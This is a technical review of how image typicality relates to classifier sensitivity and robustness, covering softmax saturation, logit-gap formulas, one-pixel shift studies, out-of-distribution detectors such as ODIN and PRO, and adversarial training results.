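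Since probabilities hardly move when a network is nearly certain, the drop near training images might reflect only greater confidence. A second measurement partly addresses this. The network's units output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the space of images divides into many regions where the logits are a linear function of the pixel values. Novak and colleagues counted how often each path crossed from one region to another and found fewer crossings near the training images. The count does not involve the softmax function, so high confidence can't lower it by flattening the probabilities. However, the count shows only that the logits follow a simpler function near the training images, and that function could still be steep.

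Novak and colleagues also compared sensitivity across individual test images, using 1,000 from each of four datasets. The networks misclassified most of the images with the highest sensitivity. But some other misclassified images had sensitivities many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images, because a network's output probabilities change little around an image it classifies confidently, even when the classification is wrong.

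Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. If the logits are about equally sensitive for every image, the sensitivity of p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). Measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs closely followed this relationship, so p alone could predict most of the variation in its sensitivity between photographs.

### Separating confidence from robustness

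Confidence affects probability changes and distance to the boundary differently. Take a classifier with two categories, and let z be the gap between their logits, so that the probability of the leading category is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let G be the gradient norm, the length of the gap's derivative with respect to the image. Then

steepest slope of the probability = p(1 − p)G, and

distance to the boundary ≈ z/G, where z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

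The table applies the formulas to three invented images.

| Image | p | Logit gap z | Gradient norm G | Slope of probability | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.999 | 6.9 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Atypical | 0.7 | 0.85 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Typical, steeper | 0.999 | 6.9 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the first two rows, the logit gap is four times as sensitive for the typical image, while the probability is about 50 times as sensitive for the atypical one. The typical image is also twice as far from the boundary. A researcher who measured logits would conclude that the network responds less to small changes in atypical images, as people often do, whereas one who measured probabilities in the same network would conclude the opposite.

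An image classified with high confidence can still be close to the boundary. The image in the third row has the same probability as the one in the first, but its gap closes three times as fast, so it is closer to the boundary than the atypical image. At that probability, a typical image is closer than the atypical one once its gradient norm exceeds about 41.

Confidence affects both measures that Azulay and Weiss used, the flip rate and the change in probability. They found that one network's confidence in a photograph predicted how stable other networks were when the photograph was shifted by one pixel, but this relationship seemed weaker than the one with typicality. This is some evidence that typicality is more than a proxy for confidence.

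The evidence would be stronger if it were based on the logit gap instead of confidence. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost indistinguishable on a graph, but with two categories they correspond to logit gaps of 6.9 and 11.5. Confidence may therefore have predicted label changes less well only because it barely varies among the most confident answers. A clearer test would compare typical and atypical photographs with the same logit gap. If the atypical ones still changed label more often, the cause would have to be that their gap changes faster as the image changes, or that the direction of the change happens to affect them more.

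Whether a perturbation changes a classifier's decision depends on its direction as well as its size. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) tested random perturbations five times as large as an adversarial perturbation known to cause a misclassification of the same image. Typically, at least one of the random perturbations caused a misclassification for fewer than 5% of the images. A one-pixel shift is neither random nor adversarial, so how often shifts change a classifier's decisions can't establish which images are closest to the decision boundary.

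### When robustness is the measure of typicality

Carlini and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to measure each image's distance to the decision boundary and compared that distance with four other scores. Each score measures in a different way how well a dataset represents an image.

| Score | An image counts as well represented if |
|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | only a relatively long perturbation changes its label |
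| Retraining | the network's output for it hardly changes after further training on other images |
| Agreement | networks of various sizes give it similar probabilities |
| Confidence | those networks assign a high probability to their top category |
| Private training | networks still classify it correctly when training includes a lot of noise to hide individual examples |

On the three datasets of small images, adversarial distance was very strongly correlated with the retraining score. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both measure an image's distance to the decision boundary, since an adversarial perturbation moves the image towards the boundary while retraining moves the boundary. On ImageNet, adversarial distance was most closely related to agreement and confidence. Confidence is less informative for MNIST digits because networks give most of them, including mislabelled ones, a probability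 of at least 0.999.

These correlations cannot show that typical images are more robust. The first score makes typical images robust by definition, even for a classifier that had learned random labels. Using confidence or agreement only partly avoids this circularity, because both come from classifiers' outputs, and confidence depends on the logit gap, which also helps determine the distance to the boundary.

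People's judgments are a more independent measure because the participants knew nothing about the networks. They assessed more than 100,000 images. Of the MNIST digits they picked as the worst of nine, 25% were in the bottom tenth by adversarial distance. Picking at random would give 10%. Always picking the digit with the shortest adversarial distance would give about 61%, the chance that a random set of nine includes at least one digit from the bottom tenth. People's choices and the network's robustness are therefore related, but far from identical.

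The instructions favoured mislabelled and ambiguous images. In the task for aeroplanes, for example, people had to pick an image that did not show an aeroplane if there was such an image, and otherwise the image in which the object was hardest to identify. They would rarely have picked an unusual aeroplane that was easy to recognise. The study therefore supports the expected link between ambiguity and short distances to the boundary, but it provides little evidence about outlying images.

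The cases where the scores conflict are more informative. The distance formula implies that the handwritten 1s that are confidently classified but fragile must have unusually steep logit gaps, as in the third row of the table of invented images. This may be partly due to the digits themselves, since one short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for images with high confidence or agreement that scored poorly both on the boundary-distance measures and under private training. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they found images labelled "shirt" that looked like dresses or shorts. They call these images memorised exceptions, because a network must learn each one individually to become so confident about it. A network can therefore be highly confident about an atypical image that lies close to the boundary.

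However, rare images do not always score badly. Some people write the digit 1 with serifs, small strokes at its ends. These 1s ranked in the lowest quarter under private training, which makes it hard for networks to learn from small groups of examples, but in the better half on other scores. An ordinary network can evidently learn a rare style easily if the training set contains enough consistent examples of it.

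### Newer vision models

The networks in these experiments are now old, and newer models are trained on far more images. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether the additional data makes models stable under one-pixel shifts. They took a crop slightly smaller than the full picture from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and moved it by one pixel, so that a row or column of pixels left one side and a new one entered on the other, as happens when a camera turns slightly.

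Besides recording labels, they used each model's internal representation to find the most similar image among 1,300 others from the same category, then checked whether a shift changed the match. The table gives the share of cases that changed, first for a random one-pixel shift and then for the most disruptive one.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Retrieved image, random shift | Retrieved image, worst shift |
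|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

ConvNeXt-L is a newer convolutional network, and DINOv2 learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. Their labels were less than half as likely to change as ResNet50's. OpenCLIP's labels were no more stable than ResNet50's, even though it learned from two billion pairs of images and captions.

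Retrieved images changed several times as often as labels, so the representation can change even when the label does not. But like a label, the retrieved image can change after a tiny movement in the representation, in this case if two candidates are almost equally similar. This is more likely for a typical photograph, which may have many close matches. Typical photographs could therefore look less stable than atypical ones on this measure even if their representations moved by the same amount.

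Shifman and Weiss did not divide their photographs by typicality. They found that DINOv2's labels were less robust on ImageNet-A, a deliberately difficult set of photographs, but difficult photographs are not necessarily atypical. Their main test also used only photographs whose main object stayed in view in every crop, which excluded some unusually framed ones.

Vision transformers can be unstable under shifts because they divide an image into a grid of separate patches, so even a small shift moves some details from one patch to the next. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes this source of error from subsampling in convolutional networks. The type of shift also matters. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a standard vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other models when the crop moved, but did better than several of them when the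 image moved by a fraction of a pixel. If typicality affects these models as it affected older ones, the size of the effect could also depend on the type of shift.

In newer models, larger changes in an image's internal representation tend to accompany wrong answers. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine everyday alterations, such as compression and changes of brightness, to images and measured how far apart the resulting representations were in six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. Average accuracy on the altered images fell roughly linearly as the representations spread further apart. This relationship concerns averages, so the representations of some individual images could still change a lot while their labels stay the same.

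### Models that answer questions about images

Multimodal models can also change their answers when an image moves by a few pixels. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested models that read a question about an image and reply in words. The questions had short fixed answers, such as yes or no, so a changed answer is comparable to a changed label. The researchers shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, wrapping the pixels that left one side around to the other.

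On 560 images, 8% of these shifts changed the answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 19% of the images had at least one such change. The figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. On a larger set of images, the rate per shift was 4% to 8% for five smaller open models. Both commercial models are several generations old, so these rates may not apply to their successors.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the model's confidence and the stability of its answers. They classed an image as stable if none of 27 alterations changed the answer. The alterations included small shifts, but also rotations of 30° and distracting text. Low confidence does not explain every change. In one example, moving a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed an open model's answer from "yes" to "no", and the probability changed by a large amount rather than just crossing 50%.

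The researchers also found that alterations that changed the answer produced larger internal changes, on average, in every layer than alterations that did not. For alterations to the image, however, this difference shrank in the last layers, where the researchers had expected it to be large. The overall size of an internal change therefore only partly predicts whether the answer will change, even close to the output.

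Different models were often unstable on different images. Among the five open models, pairwise correlations in stability ranged from 0.11 to 0.35. The networks that Azulay and Weiss tested had similar curves, which they attribute to a shared training set. The weaker agreement among newer models could be due to different training data, which would make different images atypical for each model, or to differences in design.

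Testing this would require a typicality score for each image, based on each model's training data. A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeat Azulay and Weiss's typicality analysis on current vision or multimodal models. The closest is *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025), which relates how often objects appear in CLIP's training data to how well the model handles new combinations of them. It does not measure whether small perturbations change the model's answers.

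## Inputs from outside the training distribution

A classifier gives every image one of its labels, even if the image shows none of its categories. Engineers therefore build detectors for out-of-distribution images, so that a program can reject them or ask a person. The simplest detectors use only the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top category. Others change the image slightly and judge from the classifier's response whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. Detectors of this second kind provide evidence about how typicality relates to sensitivity, but two of the best known rely on opposite observations.

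### ODIN: raising confidence

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a detector called ODIN. It uses temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. ODIN then changes every colour value by a small step ε in whichever direction raises the highest of these probabilities, S. For small steps, log S rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the colour values, so it rises more for images with a larger input gradient.

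Liang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. For unfamiliar images, they used photographs from other collections and random noise. At a temperature of 1,000, the gradient of log S in one network tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 photographs than for most of the unfamiliar sets, so by this measure the network was more sensitive to changes in familiar images. Familiar images also tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones that the network classified with the same confidence, both at this temperature and at the ordinary temperature of 1.

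To compare detectors, researchers often set the threshold so that a detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepts. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ODIN lowered this error rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Temperature scaling alone also improves detection, so the gradients are more direct evidence about sensitivity than the error rates.

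### PRO: lowering confidence

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a perturbation can lower a network's confidence more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Their method, PRO, therefore changes the image in several small steps, each meant to lower a confidence score, and keeps the lowest score it finds.

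The experiments used a standard ResNet-18 and a robust model, both trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images came from six collections: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives the average share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted.

| Detector | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 37.2% | 32.9% |
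| ODIN | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Energy score, computed from the logits | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| PRO with ordinary confidence | 31.4% | 26.4% |
| PRO with temperature-scaled confidence | 31.9% | 20.0% |

ODIN did much worse than confidence alone, unlike in its original results. Chen and colleagues suggest that ODIN also raises the model's confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. PRO improved the averages but not every result. With ordinary confidence, PRO raised the standard model's error rate on handwritten digits from 23.6% to 28.7%.

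The researchers call the robust model adversarially trained, but its training technique comes from work on compressing networks, and they chose the model for its accuracy on images with common corruptions. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The theoretical argument by Chen and colleagues applies to adversarial training. If training keeps the average worst-case loss around familiar images below E, and the top category is the correct one, then the average worst-case confidence around those images must be above exp(−E), which is about 90% when E is 0.1. Training guarantees no such minimum around unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues also found larger drops in confidence for unfamiliar images in models without robust training, so the pattern can occur without adversarial training.

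The benefit was small or absent in models with more categories. On ImageNet, applying PRO to ordinary confidence lowered the error rate only from 65.7% to 65.0% for unfamiliar images similar to the training data. Perturbations changed the confidence of familiar images more in these models, which left less difference between familiar and unfamiliar images to detect.

### Can both observations be true?

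The two methods measure confidence at different temperatures. With two categories, the ordinary confidence p has a slope of p(1 − p)G, where G is again the gradient norm of the logit gap. The corresponding formula for ODIN is

slope of log S = (1 − S)G/T.

At a temperature of 1,000, S is close to 0.5 for any ordinary logit gap, so the slope of log S is almost exactly proportional to G. The slope of p also depends on softmax saturation, so it is small when the network is nearly certain.

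The invented typical and atypical images from the previous section have confidences of 0.999 and 0.7 and gradient norms of 20 and 5. At T = 1,000, the slope of log S is 0.010 for the typical image and 0.0025 for the atypical one. The slope of ordinary confidence is 0.02 for the typical image and 1.05 for the atypical one. The same network could therefore produce both observations. At these confidences, the slope of ordinary confidence would be steeper for the typical image only if its gradient norm were more than about 210 times the atypical image's.

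The gradients that Liang and colleagues measured at equal confidence support this account. With two categories, equal confidence means the softmax is equally saturated, so a larger gradient must come from a logit gap that changes faster with the input. This inference is less certain with ten categories, because images with the same top probability can differ in their other probabilities.

With more than two categories, ODIN's high-temperature measure reflects how quickly the gap between the leading logit and the average of all the logits changes as the input changes. This gap could change quickly even while the leading logit and the runner-up rise or fall together, so ODIN's gradients do not show which images are closer to a decision boundary.

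For very small steps, the direction of the perturbation cannot explain the disagreement, because a step that raises confidence and its reverse produce changes of nearly equal size. Direction matters for longer steps because the response is curved. Part of the curvature comes from the softmax function. If a logit gap of 6.9 shrinks by 1, confidence falls by 0.17 percentage points, but if the gap grows by 1, confidence rises by only 0.06. Any curvature in the logits themselves has to be measured. Chen and colleagues found that large steps intended to lower confidence raised it for many unfamiliar images, so a straight-line approximation can fail badly.

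The results for PRO with temperature-scaled confidence suggest that saturation is not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues list a temperature of 1,000 for this version on CIFAR-10, which is high enough to avoid saturation. If familiar images lost more confidence than unfamiliar ones at that temperature, PRO should usually make detection worse. Yet its error rate on the standard model was 31.9%, compared with 48.2% for the energy score, which also avoids saturation. This comparison is imperfect because the energy score differs from unperturbed confidence at that temperature. Error rates also depend mostly on images near the detector's threshold, which may not behave like the average image.

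An experiment on one network and one set of images could settle whether saturation alone explains the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. It would measure how much confidence changes at temperatures of 1 and 1,000 when the images are perturbed upward and downward, using one very small step and several larger ones. If it does, confidence should change more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones at the high temperature, and less at the low temperature, in both directions. If curvature in the logits also matters, larger upward and downward steps should change confidence by different amounts even at the high temperature. The experimenter should also record the gap between the top two logits and any change of label.

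### Random noise and internal features

Unfamiliar images also tend to have less stable scores under random noise. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, made 25 noisy copies of each image and measured how much a score based on the class probabilities varied. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, in random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar image's score varied more about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure ranged from 61% when the unfamiliar images were textures to 78% when they were street numbers.

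Saturation could explain much of this difference, because the network is usually more confident about familiar images. It cannot explain why some very unfamiliar images had low, stable scores, which Stoica and colleagues attribute to the network being insensitive to them. When confidence is low, the probabilities can stay stable only if the differences between the logits hardly change. The network may therefore barely respond to small changes in some unfamiliar images.

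In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2025) measured features just before the logits, where softmax saturation doesn't affect them. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a minor perturbation shifted the strongest features more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, though the shifts varied widely between images. The perturbation changed only pixels that had little influence on the predicted category, but changing random pixels worked about as well for detecting unfamiliar images.

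This is the opposite of what ODIN's gradients indicate, but changes in individual features can cancel out in the logits. Regmi also tested different networks from Liang and colleagues, so it is unclear whether both patterns occur in the same network.

Networks that do not classify can show a similar pattern. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses the sensitivity of internal features in image-denoising networks as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

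### Gradients with respect to the weights

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, a detector that also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights instead of the image's pixels. It measures the size of the gradients that would push the network towards giving every category equal probability. In a network trained on ImageNet, these gradients were larger for familiar images. When the target was the predicted category instead, the gradients were smaller for familiar images.

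The formula for the last layer explains this reversal. If tⱼ is the target probability of category j, the sum of the absolute gradients is the total size of the features multiplied by Σⱼ |pⱼ − tⱼ|. Suppose there are ten categories and the nine less likely ones have equal probabilities:

| Confidence | Σⱼ \|pⱼ − tⱼ\|, equal probabilities as target | Σⱼ \|pⱼ − tⱼ\|, predicted category as target |
|---|---|---|
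| 99% | 1.78 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GradNorm measures a combination of confidence and feature size. Neither quantity shows how the output would change if the image changed, so GradNorm is only indirect evidence about perturbations. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) found larger weight gradients for unfamiliar images, the reverse of GradNorm's main result.

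### ReLU networks far from the training data

ReLU networks are built from the threshold units described in the previous section, which divide the space of images into regions where the logits are linear. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying the values of nearly any input by a large enough number makes such networks classify it with almost total confidence.

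The proof relies on these regions being finite in number and convex. A straight path cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so a straight path that continues outwards forever must eventually stay in one region. There, one logit almost always grows faster than the others, so its lead increases steadily and the probability of its category approaches 1. The only condition is that no two categories have logits with identical slopes in that region.

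In that last region, the logits remain as sensitive as before, however far out the input is, but the probabilities saturate and become almost completely insensitive. The distance to the decision boundary grows because the logit gap increases while its slope stays the same and because, for almost every direction, the region itself widens. The label of such an input is therefore very robust, even though the input is atypical.

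Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the permitted range. But after the researchers clipped the values to that range, each of the four networks with standard training still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

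Ordinary unfamiliar photographs had a weaker effect, and they lowered confidence instead of raising it. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on street numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. The theorem does not apply directly to such images because their pixel values are limited.

One proposed remedy is to add a category for inputs far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) shows that this extra category can come to dominate the original ones as the input moves farther from the data, so confidence in the original categories no longer rises without limit.

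### Outputs that settle to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as images or texts become less like the training data, a network's output often approaches a constant. For a classifier, this constant is close to the share of each category in the training data, which is the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. The researchers measured typicality for whole datasets, by how well a small model could distinguish each from the training data. The pattern appeared across eight datasets and in convolutional networks and transformers, but not for adversarial inputs.

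Part of the cause seems to be that these inputs produce a weaker signal in the network's later layers. When Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the part of those layers' response that depends on the input shrank, and the constants that each layer adds, called biases, largely determined the output.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats both this result and the growing outputs of ReLU networks as correct under different conditions, partly because softmax and normalisation layers limit a network's responses. The experiments also moved inputs away from the training data in different ways. Multiplying all the pixel values strengthens the input's signal relative to the biases, whereas the rotations and noise weakened it in later layers.

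If a network's output approaches a constant on unfamiliar images, it must vary little between them, even when they are very different. This would fit the common human pattern, but it does not prove that small changes to an image have little effect, because a function can stay near a constant and still change steeply over short distances.

The predicted label for an input from outside the training distribution may or may not be robust to small perturbations. If one category makes up most of the training data, the label may settle on that category and become stable. If all categories are equally common, their predicted probabilities become nearly equal, and a tiny change to the input may be enough to alter the label. But nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that a decision boundary is close to the input.

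Radial basis function networks illustrate this. Their logits are sums of bell-shaped curves centred on training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that their probabilities become almost equal far from the data. Suppose the logit gap between two categories is

z(x) = 10 exp(−(x − 2)²/2) − 10 exp(−(x + 2)²/2).

At x = 5, the gap is only 0.11 and confidence is 53%. Dividing the gap by its slope of 0.33 gives an estimated distance to the boundary of 0.33, but the boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 5. The straight-line estimate fails because, as x increases, the gap shrinks towards zero but never changes sign.

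### Differences besides familiarity

Most of these studies define an image's typicality by the dataset it comes from, but datasets also differ in contrast, texture and image processing. Handwritten digits on a plain background differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in almost every visual property. A network could therefore respond more strongly to one dataset because its images have sharper edges, whether or not the network had seen similar images.

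Liang and colleagues reduced this problem by training a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's categories and using the other 20 as unfamiliar images. ODIN lowered the error rate for these images only from 84.1% to 81.1%, but it lowered the same network's error rate for Tiny ImageNet crops from 72.9% to 22.7%. Differences between the image collections may account for much of ODIN's usual advantage, although the 20 categories may also have resembled the other 80.

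Many unfamiliar images also have no correct label among the classifier's classes. If a CIFAR-10 network classifies a street number as a ship and then, after a small perturbation, as a truck, both labels are wrong. The flip rate on such images still measures how consistent the network is, but not whether it keeps a correct answer.

Images with a new style but a familiar subject, such as a sketch of a dog, avoid this problem. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a classifier should ideally remain accurate on such images. Kang and colleagues used images of this kind, including sketches, but they measured how close the outputs were to a constant, not how the outputs responded to small perturbations. Measuring flip rates on photographs and sketches matched by category would test decision robustness more directly than the detectors do.

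## How training and input geometry affect the comparison with people

Atypical images are rare in a classifier's training data, so training has less influence on how the classifier responds to them. Researchers have tested how changing a network's training images or training method affects its robustness. Many of these experiments report only the average robustness over all test images, which can rise while robustness at atypical images stays the same or falls.

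### Choosing the training images

Carlini and colleagues ranked the training images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adversarial distance and trained networks on slices of 5,000 images with neighbouring ranks. They measured the average size of the adversarial perturbation needed to change each network's labels. For CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on the best-represented images were about twice as robust as networks trained on the most outlying ones. MNIST showed no significant difference, probably because almost all its digits are good examples. Networks trained on a well-represented slice were only about as robust as a network trained on the whole collection.

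The ranking makes this result more likely because it selects images that lay far from an earlier network's decision boundary, and a new network can more easily keep its boundary far from them too. Bad labels may also contribute, since about a tenth of the 5,000 most outlying images were memorised exceptions, a group that includes mislabelled and misleading pictures.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality*, measured typicality without relying on a decision boundary. They trained a network to place the images of each digit in a disc of hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Images that resemble many others end up near the centre, and unusual ones near the edge. When they removed the most atypical 1% of MNIST images from the training set, a classifier's accuracy on test images altered by a simple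 single-step adversarial attack rose from 84.72% to 93.42%. Its accuracy on unaltered digits did not change.

Atypical test digits cannot account for most of this gain. If digits as unusual as the removed ones make up about 1% of the test set, making the classifier robust at all of them would raise the average by at most 1 point, but it rose by 8.7 points. The classifier must have become more robust mainly at ordinary digits. It could even have become less robust at unusual ones, which were no longer in its training set, with little effect on the average.

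Both experiments show how atypical training images affect a classifier's boundary as a whole. But determining whether a given classifier is more robust at typical test images requires a separate result for each kind of test image.

### Adversarial training by typicality

Xu, Liu and colleagues report such results for CIFAR-100 in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021). They measure typicality by a memorisation score, which is the probability that a network classifies a training image correctly if it trained on that image, minus the probability if it did not. An image that networks get right 95% of the time after training on it and 60% of the time otherwise scores 0.35. They call training images that score above 0.15 atypical, which covers about 40% of the collection, and those that score below 0.02 typical. A test image is atypical if networks'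 accuracy on it depends to a similar degree on a single atypical training image.

They trained networks adversarially and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8 steps per colour value. The last column of the table shows accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without it, which is approximately the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack.

| Test images | Atypical images in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Correct answers that survive |
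|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | all | about 40% | about 10% | about 25% |
| Typical | all | 85% | 44% | 52% |
| Typical | none | 92% | 52% | 57% |

Adversarially trained networks were therefore much less robust on atypical images, even after accounting for their lower accuracy on those images. One network had fit the atypical training images well, keeping the right label under attack for about 80% of them, but this robustness did not carry over to similar test images. Xu and colleagues suggest that robustness requires more examples than accuracy does. For example, a rare kind of bird may have only one or two pictures in the training set, which is enough for a network to learn its label but not to learn which changes to ignore.

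Part of the gap comes from how the images were chosen. The typical test set excluded any image that standard networks classify correctly less than 80% of the time, so typical images probably had larger logit gaps from the start. The memorisation score also doesn't separate ambiguous images from outlying ones. Testing a standard network would not have helped settle the matter, because an attack of this size can make it misclassify typical and atypical images alike. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

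The last two rows of the table show that atypical training images also harm accuracy on typical test images. Xu and colleagues attribute this harm to ambiguous images, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network trained to label this picture and every slightly changed version of it as a plate must also label some images close to ordinary apples as plates. They found no such harm in standard training. They also report, as evidence, that atypical images bring the network's internal responses to different categories closer together. However, they call their measure a distance, while the formula they print measures similarity. If their numbers are similarities, they would mean the opposite.

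*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of research on memorisation, describes a related finding. The training images that standard networks classify correctly but adversarially trained networks misclassify tend to be more atypical, as measured by a score similar to the one Xu and colleagues used.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, explain why adversarial training struggles with some images. In a linear classifier with two categories, let d be an image's distance from the boundary on the correct side. The image's effect on the weights during training is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the probability of the correct category. An attack of size ε reduces d to d − ε. With ε = 0.5, this factor rises from 0.38 to 0.50 for an image at d = 0.5, but only from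 0.007 to 0.011 for an image at d = 5. Adversarial training therefore adds most to the influence of images near the boundary.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 tracked the 10,000 images that networks had misclassified most often during training. Late in adversarial training, networks began to fit these hard images, just as their adversarial accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly. In standard training, test accuracy fell only slightly at that stage. Dropping the hard images for the rest of training improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, more so in adversarial training.

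An unusual image can still be easy to classify if it is far from every other category, and the formula depends only on the distance to the boundary. The results of Lee and colleagues therefore apply best to ambiguous and mislabelled images.

### Which images a network learns faster

Training settings unrelated to the images can also favour one group over another. If a gradient descent step is too long for the curvature of the error, the weights overshoot the minimum and oscillate. Along the direction of sharpest curvature, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ₁, where η is the learning rate and λ₁ is the curvature, so the oscillation grows once ηλ₁ exceeds 2. Networks often train close to this limit without diverging, a state called the edge of stability.

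Kwag and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability, then continued training two copies from that point. One copy kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge. The other used half the learning rate, which doubled the curvature at which training becomes unstable and so moved that copy away from the edge. The copy at the edge learned the outlying and mislabelled images faster than the other copy, and the ambiguous and central images more slowly.

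To gain this advantage, outlying images had to keep pulling the weights in a common direction. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers moved each image the same distance in a random direction instead of moving them all in the same direction. Under the usual loss function for classifiers, this pull fades once the network is confident about an image, and only the mislabelled images benefited.

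They also ran a preliminary robustness test on cats and dogs, attacking 50 ambiguous test images. The ambiguous training images were further from their category's average than the outlying ones, and the copy that stayed at the edge was more robust on the ambiguous test images. When the researchers moved the outlying images further out, so that they dominated the sharpest direction instead, the other copy was more robust. Each comparison used a single training run. If the result holds up, two networks trained on the same photographs could differ in how typicality relates to robustness because of the learning rate alone.

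### Directions that the training images leave open

Training can constrain a network only in the directions in which its training images vary. This is exactly true of a linear classifier whose score is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to w, so the part of w perpendicular to all of them keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the score of any training image, but a perturbation along it changes the score.

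Suppose images vary along only one of 1,000 directions, the learned weight there is 1, and the other 999 weights are still about 0.05. These small weights have a combined length of 0.05 × √999 ≈ 1.6, more than the learned weight. A perturbation must have length 2 to move an image with a score of 2 to the boundary along the direction in which images vary, but only 2/√(1 + 1.6²) ≈ 1.1 if it can use every direction.

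In a linear classifier, the unused directions bring the boundary closer by the same factor for every image, so they cannot make atypical images more or less robust than typical ones. In a nonlinear network, the slopes left over in these directions can vary from place to place, and they might be steeper where training images are sparse. That would make atypical images more fragile, but it needs to be measured. Real photographs also vary a little in every direction, so training on them constrains every direction at least slightly. The constraints are probably weakest for fine detail, which varies least and which gradient descent learns last.

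Salvatore and colleagues measured how many directions a category takes up in a trained network. They started from images of random noise and changed each one until the network assigned it to a chosen category with at least 90% probability. They then computed the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance of the resulting images along their jth principal component. The ratio equals k when the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others.

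| Images | Colour values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one category | 3,072 | about 10 |
| A standard network's category | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| The most robust networks' categories, on average | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 |
| CLIP's images for one description | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

For CLIP, which matches images with text, the criterion was high similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". The region of images that met this criterion was just as large when the phrase was replaced with a string of meaningless letters.

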